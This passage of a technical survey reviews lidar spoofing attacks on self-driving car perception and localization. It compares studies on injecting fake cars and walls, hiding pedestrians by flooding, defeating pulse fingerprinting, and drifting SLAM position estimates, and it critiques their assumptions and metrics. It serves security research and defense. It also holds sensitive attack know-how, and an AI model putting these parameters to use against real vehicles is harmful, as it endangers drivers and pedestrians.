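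This assumes that the attacker can reproduce the group at its new position and height. The edited scans also had features that a real scan would not. The software added false points without deleting the real ones in the same directions, and stretching can put points between scan lines. The false points came from a 16-line lidar, while the road scans came from a 64-line one. Apollo also made the attack easier. One fake obstacle made from 20 false points contained 283 points in total because Apollo's top-down grid had merged them with points from the road surface.

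As a physical check, the team recorded five more sets of spoofed points and applied the same rotation, shift and stretch to them. With 60 points, 90% of these attacks worked. The attack therefore tolerates variation between recordings, but the team still moved the points in software after the sensor had recorded them. In Baidu's planning simulator, the fake obstacle made a car stop from 43 km/h within a second. This requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, which is more than most cars can manage. The simulator allowed it because it does not model vehicle physics.

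A car at close range returns about 2,000 points, yet detectors could mistake 60 points for one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to the fact that real cars return few points when they are far away or partly hidden. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 m ahead, where nothing could be hiding the rest of the car. All three detectors they tested still detected every car, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 10%. Moving the points of 100 distant cars closer had the same result.

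An attacker doesn't need to search for a weakness in a particular detector. Sun's team built 200 sparse point patterns, half from real KITTI cars and half by ray casting a 3D car model with parts hidden. They moved each false point to the nearest laser direction and merged the pattern into the scan. Across about 15,000 KITTI scans, patterns of more than 60 points fooled each detector over 80% of the time.

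The study assumes that an attacker can place up to 200 points in a chosen pattern. Its physical test used only two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, which were recorded by spoofing a real sensor in the laboratory and then inserted into KITTI road scans. These patterns succeeded 88% of the time against Apollo 5.0, 98% against PointPillars and 75% against PointRCNN. Because the rates come from thousands of scans but only two recorded attacks, they don't show how reliably a spoofer can produce a usable pattern.

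Sun and colleagues also tested imprecise spoofing by multiplying the points' coordinates by random factors close to 1, which moves points along their beams, as a timing error would. The attack still worked about 70% of the time when the average displacement was about 10 cm.

### Random clusters and points tied to beams

A fake car made only of lidar points is less likely to fool a system that also has a camera. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that such a car fooled three of four detectors that combine the two sensors less than about 5% of the time. They then devised the frustum attack, which puts the false points directly in front of or behind a real car. A single camera image shows a car's direction but not its distance, so the image is consistent with the false points too. The attack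 is named after the pyramid-shaped region that the car's outline marks out in front of the camera.

Hallyburton's team found that false points scattered at random worked about as well as points copied from real, partly hidden cars. The random points had standard deviations of 0.1 m along the line of sight, 0.5 m sideways and 0.2 m vertically. But a real lidar may not have enough beams to record such a cluster, most of which fits in an area 2 m wide and 0.8 m tall. At 30 m, the VLP-16's scan lines are about a metre apart and its measurements along a line are 10 cm apart, so the sensor could record about 20 points there, not the 200 allowed in the study. The attack might still work, since fewer than 20 points were enough on average for nearly all detectors in the study.

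In the headline result, nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 m away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of point count and distance produced a false detection. The team ran about 11 million attacks per detector, and KITTI has fewer than 30,000 labelled cars, so there were several hundred attacks per car. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one in 400 would succeed 98% of the time. The figure is therefore closer to the success rate of an attacker who always knows the best settings than to that of a single attack.

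In the physical check, Hallyburton and colleagues moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther behind a real car while the lidar and the spoofer stood still. This confirms that a spoofer can control the distance of false points on a VLP-16, but it gives no success rate.

In 2022, Yang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, confined each false point to one of the sensor's laser rays, with at most one false point per ray. Their search could change only a point's distance. With fewer than 100 points, it had these success rates on KITTI:

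| Detector | Hide pedestrian / cyclist / car | Create pedestrian / cyclist / car |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 100% / 100% / 84% | 22% / 42% / 29% |
| SECOND | 51% / 50% / 51% | 99% / 99% / 18% |

The attack hides an object by adding points above it, without removing the object's own points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on PointPillars because that detector groups points into vertical columns, which mix the added points with the real ones below.

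Restricting points to rays rules out positions that no lidar could report, but the study still assumes perfect control of distance along each ray. It also adds false points to the scan without removing the real ones, so a ray can contain both. The study had no physical test. Its search tunes each distance to a particular detector, and the 10 cm error later measured on a VLP-16 might undo some of that tuning.

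### An error model based on measurements

The model by Sato and colleagues starts with the pattern the attacker wants and shifts each point along its beam:

false point = intended point + (r + w + b) × beam direction

The beam direction is a vector one metre long that points from the sensor towards the intended point, so the sum in brackets is a shift in metres. The three errors have different causes:

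- r comes from timing randomization. The software draws a new value for every point, from a distribution that depends on the sensor. For the VLP-16, r is always zero.
- w is the error within a scan. It also differs from point to point, with a standard deviation of 10 cm.
- b is the error between scans, with a standard deviation of 35 cm. All points in a scan share one value.

Suppose the attacker wants a point 10 m from a VLP-16, and the software draws 8 cm for w and −30 cm for b. The point then appears at 9.78 m, in exactly the intended direction. Its neighbour has the same b but a different w.

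The model applies pulse fingerprinting before these shifts by keeping a random selection of the intended points and discarding the rest. For the XT32, it keeps 100, close to the 113 false points that got through in the laboratory. This favours the attacker, because it assumes that the surviving points belong to the chosen pattern, whereas the 113 came from randomly timed pulses. The model also does not simulate lasers firing together, so neighbouring points can have different distances even where a real sensor would give them the same one.

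Sato's team compared the measured errors with noise taken from the frustum study. Attacks generally succeeded less often with the frustum noise, and the team concluded that the earlier work had greatly overestimated the errors. But the frustum figures describe how to scatter a cluster of random points, and Sato's team applied them to every point of a carefully drawn car. This moves the car a metre along the road and a metre upwards and jumbles it sideways. The comparison shows that large errors ruin a car-shaped pattern. It is weak evidence that the frustum study underestimated its own attack, because that attack did not need such a pattern.

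The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper gives average differences of 96% for scans without errors and 70% for the frustum noise. These can't both be percentage points. If the frustum noise lowers success by 70 points, the rate with measured errors must be at least 70%, so removing the errors can raise it by at most 30 points.

### Injection results by sensor and training data

For the detector tests, Sato's team put a fake car into a KITTI scene at 15 distances, from touching the front of the car to 14 m ahead. They ran five detectors trained on KITTI, and further versions of PointPillars trained on other data. The table gives a selection of the success rates:

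| Timing errors from | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, KITTI | PV-RCNN, KITTI | PointPillars, Waymo | PointPillars, nuScenes | PointPillars, Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (none) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helios | 2% | 54% | 24% | 26% | 100% | 48% |
| RealSense L515 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Livox Horizon | 39% | 35% | 17% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| OS1-32 | 47% | 38% | 23% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
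| Leddar Pixell | 60% | 21% | 43% | 36% | 100% | 1% |

*The second part of each column heading is the training data.*

Only the timing errors differ between rows. The scan lines, beam spacing and background come from KITTI's lidar, so the Helios row represents a KITTI scan with Helios-like errors. Those errors are about twice as large as the measured firing intervals imply, because of the conversion mistake in the laboratory results. PointPillars' fall from 100% to 2% might be smaller with the correct value of 0.75 m.

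Timing randomization clearly helps most of these detectors, but more randomization is not always better. PointPillars trained on KITTI detected the fake car 2% of the time with Helios errors and 60% of the time with Pixell errors. The Pixell's maximum error is over a hundred times the Helios's typical error. The higher rate can't come from a more realistic fake car, because the Pixell errors scatter the car's points over more than a hundred metres. A possible explanation comes from Shadow Hack, in which KITTI-trained detectors reported a car where the point cloud had a hole. Very large errors move most of the points out of the area and may leave such a hole. That wouldn't explain why the rate also rises for the version trained on Waymo, unless that version has the same weakness.

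The version trained on nuScenes detected the fake car every time, at every level of error. It also reported a car when the software kept only 10 of the car's points. This detector may report cars too readily in KITTI scans, which come from a different sensor than its training data. A control with equally scattered points but no car pattern would show how many of these successes depend on the attacker's pattern.

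Fingerprinting did little to stop fake cars in these tests. Keeping only 100 points lowered the average success rate by 3%, and the effect became large only at 10 points. Adding fingerprinting to timing randomization sometimes raised the success rate. The average over the five randomized sensors rose from 21% to 41% against PV-RCNN, and from 16% to 33% against PointPillars trained on Waymo. Fewer false points should not make a fake car more convincing, so these increases are another reason to suspect that the test counts some detections that the pattern didn't cause.

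### Removing points or scattering them

The removal model uses the share of points that the attack displaced at each horizontal angle in tests on a real sensor. For a VLP-16, the share is close to 100% in the middle of the attacked sector and falls towards the sides. The software applies the attack to each point with that probability. In the two-step attack on the minimum-distance filter, an affected point moves to distance zero and disappears. In the flooding attack, it moves to a random distance along its beam, and the software deletes it only if it falls outside the sensor's range. The edited scan therefore contains some of the noise that a real flood leaves.

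In most cases, flooding hid the car about as often as the two-step attack, even though it removes fewer points. When the simulation removed the shares of points measured for the Helios, the success rate was 35% lower on average than with the shares measured for the VLP-16. Sato's team attributes the difference to timing randomization, but in the laboratory, flooding removed about as large a share of points from the Horizon, which also randomizes its timing, as from the VLP-16. The Helios result may depend more on how well the attacker's beam covered that sensor.

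Fingerprinting was much more effective against attacks that hide real cars than against fake cars, cutting the success rate by 63% on average. The same 100 points that can make a detector report a fake car are too few to hide a real one. Training data had opposite effects on the two attacks, because a detector that needs little evidence to report a car will detect a real car with missing points but will also report a fake one. Versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft data often reported fake cars but seldom missed real ones under attack, while versions trained on Waymo's or Apollo's data resisted fake cars better but missed real ones more often.

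### ATLAS and nine recent detectors

Sato's tests used detectors from 2021 or earlier that process one scan at a time. ATLAS, released in June 2026, tests nine newer systems against digital spoofing, some of which combine up to 32 scans. Zhang and colleagues produced twelve attacked versions of Waymo's validation recordings, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds. Each drive alternates between 32 normal scans and 32 attacked ones, with each block lasting about 3.2 seconds.

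To inject a car, the software replays the lidar points of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the Waymo data. It uses 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points, and places them 15 to 20 m ahead of the attacked car and up to 3 m to either side. In half of the injection tests, the fake car keeps its position relative to the attacked car. In the other half, it stays at a fixed place on the road while the attacked car drives towards it, and is 15 to 20 m ahead in the last attacked scan.

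The software sorts real and false points into a grid of 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 laser angles, and applies these rules in each direction:

- If a false point lies behind every real one, the software discards it.
- If it is the nearest point, it hides all the real ones. In 1% of cases the nearest real point behind it survives as a second return.
- If it falls between two real points, it hides only those farther away.

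For removal, the software aims a sector 10° to 60° wide at a real vehicle and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in that sector. The deletion rates come from an earlier spoofing study on moving vehicles, as does the distance-dependent chance that the attack works in a given scan.

| Detector | Input | Score without attack | Fake car, fewest points, moving along | Fake car, most points, fixed on road | Car hidden, 20° sector | Car hidden, 60° sector |
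|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 11% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 11% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 7% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 12% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 12% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 14% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
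| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 13% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 14% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

*The score is Waymo's mean average precision, out of 100. The last four columns are attack success rates.*

The main finding is that stronger detectors are better at resisting point removal but more vulnerable to point injection. Sun's team had already seen the injection effect in 2020, when attacks on PointPillars and PointRCNN succeeded more often as training made the detectors more accurate.

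The table suggests that using several scans affects attack success more than a detector's accuracy does. DSVT scores 74.0 without an attack, almost as high as MSF and PTT, but it uses a single scan and its results under attack are close to those of the weaker single-scan detectors. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raised the success of fake cars from 32% to 45% and lowered the success of removal from 77% to 59%. CenterFormer uses one scan and scores about the same as the four-scan CenterPoint without an attack, but fake cars succeed against it 34% of the time and removal succeeds 73% of the time. MSF and PTT start from the four-scan CenterPoint's proposals, so the four multi-scan systems are not independent evidence.

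Even detectors that combine several scans rely mostly on the current one. In one removal test, the four-scan CenterPoint missed the car about 47% of the time in the first attacked scan and 90% of the time once all four scans were attacked. The miss rate fell to about 15% as soon as one normal scan arrived, although the other three still had missing points.

Zhang's team offers another explanation for the weakness to fake cars. Developers often train detectors on scans with extra vehicles pasted in, without making them fit the surroundings, so the detectors may learn that pasted vehicles are normal. The team tested this indirectly by adding a memory of occupied space to PHiM. The memory helped slightly against removal but raised the success rate of fake cars by about three percentage points, even though it checks for inconsistencies before PHiM detects anything. A more direct test would be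 to train the same detector with and without pasted vehicles.

If the explanation is right, the injection results are also harder to apply to real attacks. ATLAS pastes clean copies of Waymo vehicles into Waymo scans, so the results closely resemble the detectors' training data. A spoofed car with distance errors and unusual intensities would resemble that data less, and the stronger detectors might lose their disadvantage.

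Fake cars barely affect the standard accuracy score. In the hardest test, MSF-8f output boxes for 54% of the fake cars, but its score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. The score covers all the vehicles and pedestrians in Waymo's recordings, so one extra box per scan changes it little, even though a false box in the self-driving car's path is a serious error.

### What ATLAS assumes about the sensor

ATLAS models the geometry of a scan carefully, but it still idealizes the attack:

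| Assumption in ATLAS | Evidence from real sensors |
|---|---|
| Every false point lands exactly where the attacker wants it | Errors of about 10 cm within a scan and 35 cm between scans on a VLP-16, and far larger ones with timing randomization |
| The sensor accepts a chosen pattern of up to 1,000 points | Sato's team judged this possible on one of seven sensors |
| The nearest return hides those behind it | Many sensors keep the strongest return, whatever its distance |
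| False points have normal intensities for their distance | Spoofed points in Sato's laboratory were much brighter than reflections |
| Removed points vanish | Flooding moves many of them to random distances |
| Removal is equally likely across the sector | On a VLP-16 it weakens towards the sides |
| Waymo's lidar responds like the sensors in earlier studies | No public spoofing measurements exist for Waymo's lidar |

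Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. If a fake car 4.5 m long moves 35 cm nearer or farther, its box still has an IoU of 0.86 with the intended one. The car must shift by at least about 80 cm to fail the 0.7 requirement, and the between-scan error on a VLP-16 would cause a shift that large in only about 2% of scans. Timing randomization is a much bigger problem because it changes the car's shape.

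The removal results are sensitive to the assumed removal rate. For a 20° sector, the software deletes 100% of the points, and PTT loses the car 99% of the time. For a 30° sector, it deletes 99% of the points, and PTT loses the car 79% of the time. If the car normally returns 1,000 points, the difference is about ten surviving points. No laboratory measurement is precise enough to guarantee that the difference between 99% and 100% would hold on another sensor. In a real flood, noise would also surround those ten points and could hide them or, by chance, look like part of a car.

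ATLAS keeps only the nearest return, which probably makes injection too hard in some scenes. If a real car is 12 m ahead, ATLAS discards any false points behind it. A lidar that keeps the strongest return might report a bright false point at 18 m and lose the real one at 12 m. The frustum attack depends on placing points behind a real car, so ATLAS would remove much of it before the detector ran.

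### Why the success rates are not comparable

The published rates for fake cars run from about 75% in 2019 to nearly 100% for the frustum attack, and then down to between 32% and 54% in the hardest ATLAS test. This could look as if detectors have improved, but each study counts something different:

| Study | A fake car succeeds if | A real car is hidden if | The rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
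| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Apollo reports an obstacle in the target area | – | Scans |
| Sun and colleagues | The detector reports a vehicle at the target location | – | Scans |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, "attackable" cars | The detector reports a car near the false points | The detector no longer finds the targeted car | Cars, with one success in several hundred attempts enough |
| Sato and colleagues | Any box overlaps the fake car | No box overlaps the real car | Trials at 15 distances |
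| Zhang and colleagues (ATLAS) | A box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the fake car | No box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the real car | Attacked scans |

The last two rows differ in how accurately a box must be placed to count as a detection. For a correctly sized box around a car 4.5 m long, ATLAS allows an error of up to 0.8 m along the road, while Sato's team allows up to 4.5 m. Suppose a detector processes 100 scans and misplaces the box by at most 0.8 m in 40 of them, by 0.8 to 4.5 m in 35, and by more than that in 25. If the car is fake, the attack succeeds 40% of the time under the ATLAS rule and 75% under Sato's. If the car is real and the attacker wants to hide it, the success rates are 60% and 25%.

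The factor for converting one rate into the other depends on how many boxes fall in the middle group, and that number changes with the detector and the attack.

The strict rule may also contribute to the main ATLAS finding. A detector that places boxes more accurately will reach an IoU of 0.7 more often, for both damaged real cars and fake ones. It will therefore seem more resistant to removal and more vulnerable to injection, even if it reports the same cars as a less accurate detector. The ATLAS definition of a hidden car also includes cars that a detector would have missed without an attack, which further disadvantages weaker detectors. Sun's earlier result suggests that scoring alone does not explain the weakness to fake cars, because that study required no particular overlap. Zhang's team has released the code that generates the attacks, so other researchers could rerun the nine detectors,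 count any overlap as a detection and see how much of the pattern remains.

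## Spoofing of moving vehicles and complete driving systems

Digital tests such as ATLAS assume that an attacker can keep altering a lidar's scans while the car is moving. Until recently, little physical evidence supported this assumption. In earlier physical tests, the target moved at 5 km/h at most, the longest attack distance was 15 m, and no test involved a vehicle driven by software. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car at speeds up to 60 km/h and from as far as 110 m away. They also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, but at much lower speeds.

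### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a closed private road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The spoofer stood at the roadside, 10 m from the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and checked whether a detector found the pedestrian in the scans. The attack began when the car was 110 m from the spoofer, but the team calculated success rates only from about 80 m, where the car had reached its intended speed.

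The results at 60 km/h differ between the two lidars:

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack success | Horizon, missed without attack | Hesai AT128, attack success | AT128, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
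| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

*The "missed without attack" columns are 100% minus the published detection rates.*

The study's main result, a success rate of at least 96% down to the braking distance of 20 m, comes from the Horizon, which has timing randomization. This distance does not include reaction time. A car that needs half a second to react travels another 8 m at this speed, so it would have to detect the pedestrian from about 28 m away, a distance at which the attack still worked.

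Speed made no clear difference. At 20 to 30 m, the attack on the Horizon succeeded 97% of the time at 10 km/h and 96% at 60 km/h. But the samples are small, because at 60 km/h the car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds. At ten scans per second, four runs give about 24 scans for each row of the table, so a rate of 96% would be 23 scans out of 24.

The attack had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. At 10 to 20 m it removed 93%, and the detector found the pedestrian in 15% of scans. The digital tests in ATLAS were similarly sensitive to the last few remaining points.

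The AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, and Sato and colleagues developed a new version of their flooding attack to overcome it. In the laboratory, the new version removed all of the AT128's points in a sector 20° wide and 96% of the XT32's, compared with at most about 20% for the ordinary flood. The XT32 had been the best example of a sensor that resists point removal, because its fingerprint stopped the ordinary flood almost completely in the team's earlier study. It still has some protection over wide angles, since the new attack removed only 38% of its points in a 60° sector. In an outdoor test with a stationary XT32, the new attack hid a car 12 m away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. The team did not try it on a moving XT32.

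On the road, the attack on the AT128 worked perfectly beyond 50 m. Its success rate dropped to 50% at 20 to 30 m, which the team attributes to scans in which its equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light. But the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of scans at that distance without an attack, so if a success is any scan in which the detector misses the pedestrian, the attack had no visible effect there.

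The longer distances still matter for the AT128. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan from 70 m to 50 m, and a tracker could have used those detections to keep track of the pedestrian as later ones became patchy. The attack removed those early detections. The high-speed test had no tracker, so how much this would change a car's behaviour is unknown.

### A false wall at the same speed

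The team tested injection on the VLP-32C, whose firing times are predictable. They injected a false wall at a fixed position on the road and drove towards it at 60 km/h. The wall averaged 248 points at 50 to 60 m, 1,016 at 20 to 30 m and 410 within the last 10 m.

Even the highest count is about a tenth of the 9,711 points the team had injected into a stationary VLP-32C. Much of the difference comes from the width of the attacked area. At 25 m, the wall covered about 10° of the lidar's view, which made it 4.6 m wide, enough to block a lane. In the last 10 m it covered less than 5°, which made it about 40 cm wide at 5 m.

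ATLAS allows an attacker up to 1,000 points at 15 to 20 m, an upper limit that is roughly realistic for this older sensor. But the results reported for the high-speed test include only points and angles, with no detector output, so the team's conclusion that a car would have to brake hard is an inference.

### A vehicle driven by Autoware

To test a complete driving system, the team used a small electric vehicle with a VLP-32C and an older version of Autoware. In the removal test, an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV stood in the vehicle's path. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of it. Under the attack, Autoware failed to detect the mock car and the vehicle drove into it.

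The removal test ran at 5 km/h to avoid damage, no faster than the earlier physical tests. The low speed made the target easier to follow, but the attack had to last longer. The vehicle took about 25 seconds to reach the mock car, whereas a car at 60 km/h goes from 70 m away to 20 m away in three seconds. At 5 km/h a vehicle can also stop within centimetres, so reliable detection even in the last few metres could have prevented the crash.

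In the injection test, the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. Autoware's detector in these tests groups neighbouring points into clusters instead of using a neural network. Such a detector can register a false wall that doesn't look like a car, which should make injection easier. Removal should be harder, because a small leftover cluster can still count as an obstacle.

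The paper doesn't report how many times either test was run, so the results demonstrate the attacks but don't establish a success rate. Yahia and colleagues also used mirrors to create a phantom obstacle that stopped an Autoware vehicle travelling at 8 km/h.

Nobody has tested whether spoofing can make a self-driving car hit a pedestrian at 60 km/h. The high-speed removal tests and the crash used different lidars, detectors and targets, and a person drove the car in the high-speed tests. All the tests took place on a private road. The attack system assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and only one type of vehicle ran Autoware.

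Sato and colleagues nevertheless see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, although they note that robotaxis may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving car developers. They suggest that driving software should look for the random pattern a flood leaves in the point cloud and slow the vehicle when it finds one. This check would complement the alarm that Cao's team wrote for empty sectors.

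### Vehicles with several lidars

Many self-driving cars have more than one lidar, so an object hidden from one may remain visible to another. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025), using a digital twin, a virtual car running Autoware in a simulated Tokyo district. They compared a single roof lidar with two lidars stacked 7 cm apart and three in a row 55 cm apart. Every attack affected only the central lidar.

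The team simulated two attacks by editing the scans. The first moved up to 400 of an object's points backwards by one to three metres. The second deleted every point in a sector up to 40° wide, as in the attack on the minimum-distance filter. Each attack's success rate was the share of previously detected objects that the detector missed after the attack.

For vehicles, a second lidar cut the success rate of the first attack by about 75% and that of the second by about 65%. With three lidars, the cut was about 83% for both. The paper also reports that, under the first attack, the detector found about 30% of vehicles with one lidar and over 99% with two or three. That would mean a cut of more than 98% in the attack's success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Extra lidars clearly helped in this simulation, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

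The pedestrian results say much less, because with a single lidar the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack.

Some of the benefit comes from the test's design, because an attack that deletes points from one of two stacked lidars leaves the other with a complete scan, much like that of an ordinary car with one lidar. The vehicles that remain hidden are presumably those the detector can find only with points from both lidars.

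Lee and colleagues took the attacker's abilities from earlier studies and assumed that the spoofing worked, without checking the attack model on real sensors. On a real car, a beam wide enough to stay on a moving lidar might also hit a second lidar 7 cm away. The simulation excludes this by design, and it doesn't include the flooding attack.

The virtual lidars also shared over 99% of their field of view. Sato's team expects much less overlap on real cars, because lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, and points out that an attacker could use several spoofers. The two studies are compatible, because Lee's result applies to areas that at least two lidars cover and only one attacker's beam reaches. How much of the road ahead meets both conditions depends on the car.

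### Localization: measured signals in a simulated city

Spoofing can also mislead a car about its own position. An error of 0.29 m on a local road, or 0.74 m on a highway, is enough to make the car touch a lane line.

Fukunaga and Sugawara, in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (2024), first measured what an attacker can do and then simulated the consequences. SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, is software that builds a map from lidar scans while estimating the vehicle's position on it. Indoors, the researchers injected about 100 points per scan into a VLP-16 on a slowly moving robot. Outdoors, with a stationary sensor, they counted false points at four distances from 5 m to 40 m and fitted a curve:

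false points per scan = 66.7 × exp(−0.063 × distance in metres)

The fitted curve gives 49 points at 5 m, 19 at 20 m and 5 at 40 m. The researchers attribute the decline to scattering in the air, but clear air removes far too little light for that. At the fitted rate, the light would lose half its intensity every 11 m, and lidars could not work at 100 m. The decline more likely comes from the beam spreading or from errors in aiming it. The thousand points injected at 60 km/h confirm that other equipment would produce a different curve.

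In the simulation, a car drove through a city at 40 km/h with no satellite positioning, and random false points appeared behind it, outside the area covered by its object detector. The longest attack, over 40 m of road, turned a 5° downhill slope on the car's map into a 5° uphill one. In a separate run, an attack over only 5 m of road made the car's estimated position drift until it was 5 m off to the side more than 100 m later. The planned path also turned by 3°, which would take the car into the opposite lane after 35 m.

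The second result is surprisingly large for such a weak attack. The car was 25 to 30 m past the spoofer, where the fitted curve gives 10 to 14 false points per scan, and the attack lasted less than half a second. If the simulation used that curve here, fewer than a hundred false points in total caused the drift, while a single normal scan had room for about 19,000. The simulated SLAM program may be fragile. Repeated runs with small random changes to the scans, but no attack, would show how much it drifts anyway. The study covers one scene, and the researchers call for a real end-to-end test.

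### Localization: a real robot

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on three lidar-only localization programs, in simulation and on a real ground robot. One attack flooded an 80° sector with noise, and the other injected a false wall.

| Localization program | Flood, simulated | Flood, real robot | False wall, simulated | False wall, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
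| KISS-ICP | 8.8 m | 8.4 m | 16.7 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 2.6 m | 6.1 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 3.8 m | 4.2 m | 3.0 m | 2.8 m |

*Position errors. The simulated values are averages for the most vulnerable group of attack positions.*

Four of the six pairs agree to within half a metre, but some of this agreement is probably luck, because the simulated errors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 6 m. The two columns also define error differently. For the real robot, it is the distance to the nearest point on the normal path, so an estimate 5 m too far along the correct path would count as zero error.

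As Nagata and colleagues conclude, removal was more effective than injection in the real test, against all three programs. They also conclude that injection was more effective in simulation, but the simulated results were mixed. Removal was more effective against hdl_localization, and in a separate simulation of the best attack position, the flood (removal) caused an error of 14.1 m and the false wall (injection) 11.0 m. The difference between the simulated and real results comes mostly from KISS-ICP, against which the false wall was over three times as effective in simulation as on the robot.

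The team has a good explanation for that gap. On the robot, the attack could alter only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 scan lines, so the wall it produced was much less complete than the simulated one. The simulation overestimated what the attacker could do. Measuring the injected points would have corrected this, whereas modeling the lidar's optics would not have.

The robot's errors of several metres also depend on the setting. The team limited the lidar's range to 50 m, which removed distant landmarks, and chose a place where the important landmarks lay in nearly the same direction. In simulation, a spoofer at a random position caused an average error of only about 1 m.

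Both localization studies report errors of several metres, but the robot experiment does not confirm the city simulation because the attacks differed. In the simulation, Fukunaga and Sugawara's attacker added a few random points, and the error grew after the attack had ended. Nagata's attacker overwrote a large part of each of the robot's scans. A physical test of Fukunaga and Sugawara's attack would need a comparable program, a route of over 100 m and the same small number of false points.

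A later study, *D-SLAMSpoof*, weakens two of these limits. In its real-world demonstration, a moving false shape misled a localization program in surroundings with many landmarks, where two older injection patterns had no effect. The program also used an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation and which a laser can't influence. *D-SLAMSpoof* also proposes a defense that compares the lidar's position estimate with inertial measurements and switches to the inertial measurements when the two disagree. This comparison detected attacks with over 90% accuracy.

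None of these physical tests shows a car leaving its lane. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, simulated a lane departure with Autoware in AWSIM. They gradually shifted walls, poles and other parts of the surroundings in the virtual lidar's view. The position error reached 23 m, and still exceeded 7 m when Autoware also used inertial and speed data. The virtual car left its lane and missed traffic signals.

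This attack would be difficult to reproduce with a laser. In the densest scene, the altered surface was 15 m tall and 40 m wide. In the stationary tests, it moved 10 cm per second, or 1 cm per scan at ten scans per second. The simulation also leaves out the 35 cm jumps between scans that Sato's team measured on a VLP-16, although averaging over many scans might reduce their effect.

### From a false point to a collision

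An altered scan leads to an accident only if the error persists through every later stage of the driving system. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces these stages and the conditions under which an error passes each one. The table applies this approach to the evidence on lidar spoofing.

| Step | Physical test | Software test |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing alters a moving lidar's scans | Up to 60 km/h | Assumed |
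| A detector misses an object in those scans | Pedestrian, up to 60 km/h | Yes |
| The car hits the missed object | Inflatable car, 5 km/h | Yes |
| The car stops for a false object | False wall, 15 km/h | Yes, from 43 km/h |
| A false moving object misleads tracking and prediction | No | Proposed in the survey |
| The error survives fusion with a camera | No | Yes |
| The error survives a second lidar | No | Yes, less often |
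| Spoofing shifts the estimated position | Ground robot | Yes |
| The shifted position takes the car out of its lane | No | Yes |

Distance is the main obstacle to causing an emergency stop. The false object has to appear close to the car, and according to the survey, spoofing an object within 5 m is difficult on modern sensors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead create a false car farther away and make it appear to move. The real car's software might then predict a collision and brake. The attacker would have to keep the false car's track consistent over many scans.

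A removal attack has to continue without long interruptions, because trackers tolerate a few missed detections. In the survey, a success rate below 90% per scan counts as a reason to doubt that the attack is continuous. By that rule, the attack on the Horizon at 60 km/h is continuous until the car is 20 m from the pedestrian, and the attack on the AT128 only until 40 m.

Simplified software can also give misleading results. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a prediction model and treat the result as a driving system. But Apollo smooths the paths of detected objects and may not predict the movement of slow ones, so an error that affects the output of the simplified system may not affect Apollo's.

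Fusion with other types of sensor is the largest untested step. The survey covers attacks on cameras, radar and other sensors as well as lidar. Researchers had evaluated only four of its 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines sensors. Cao's deletion tests showed that a camera does not guarantee safety, but the models in those tests needed lidar points to locate an object. A car that can brake on camera or radar evidence alone might have stopped for the inflatable car.
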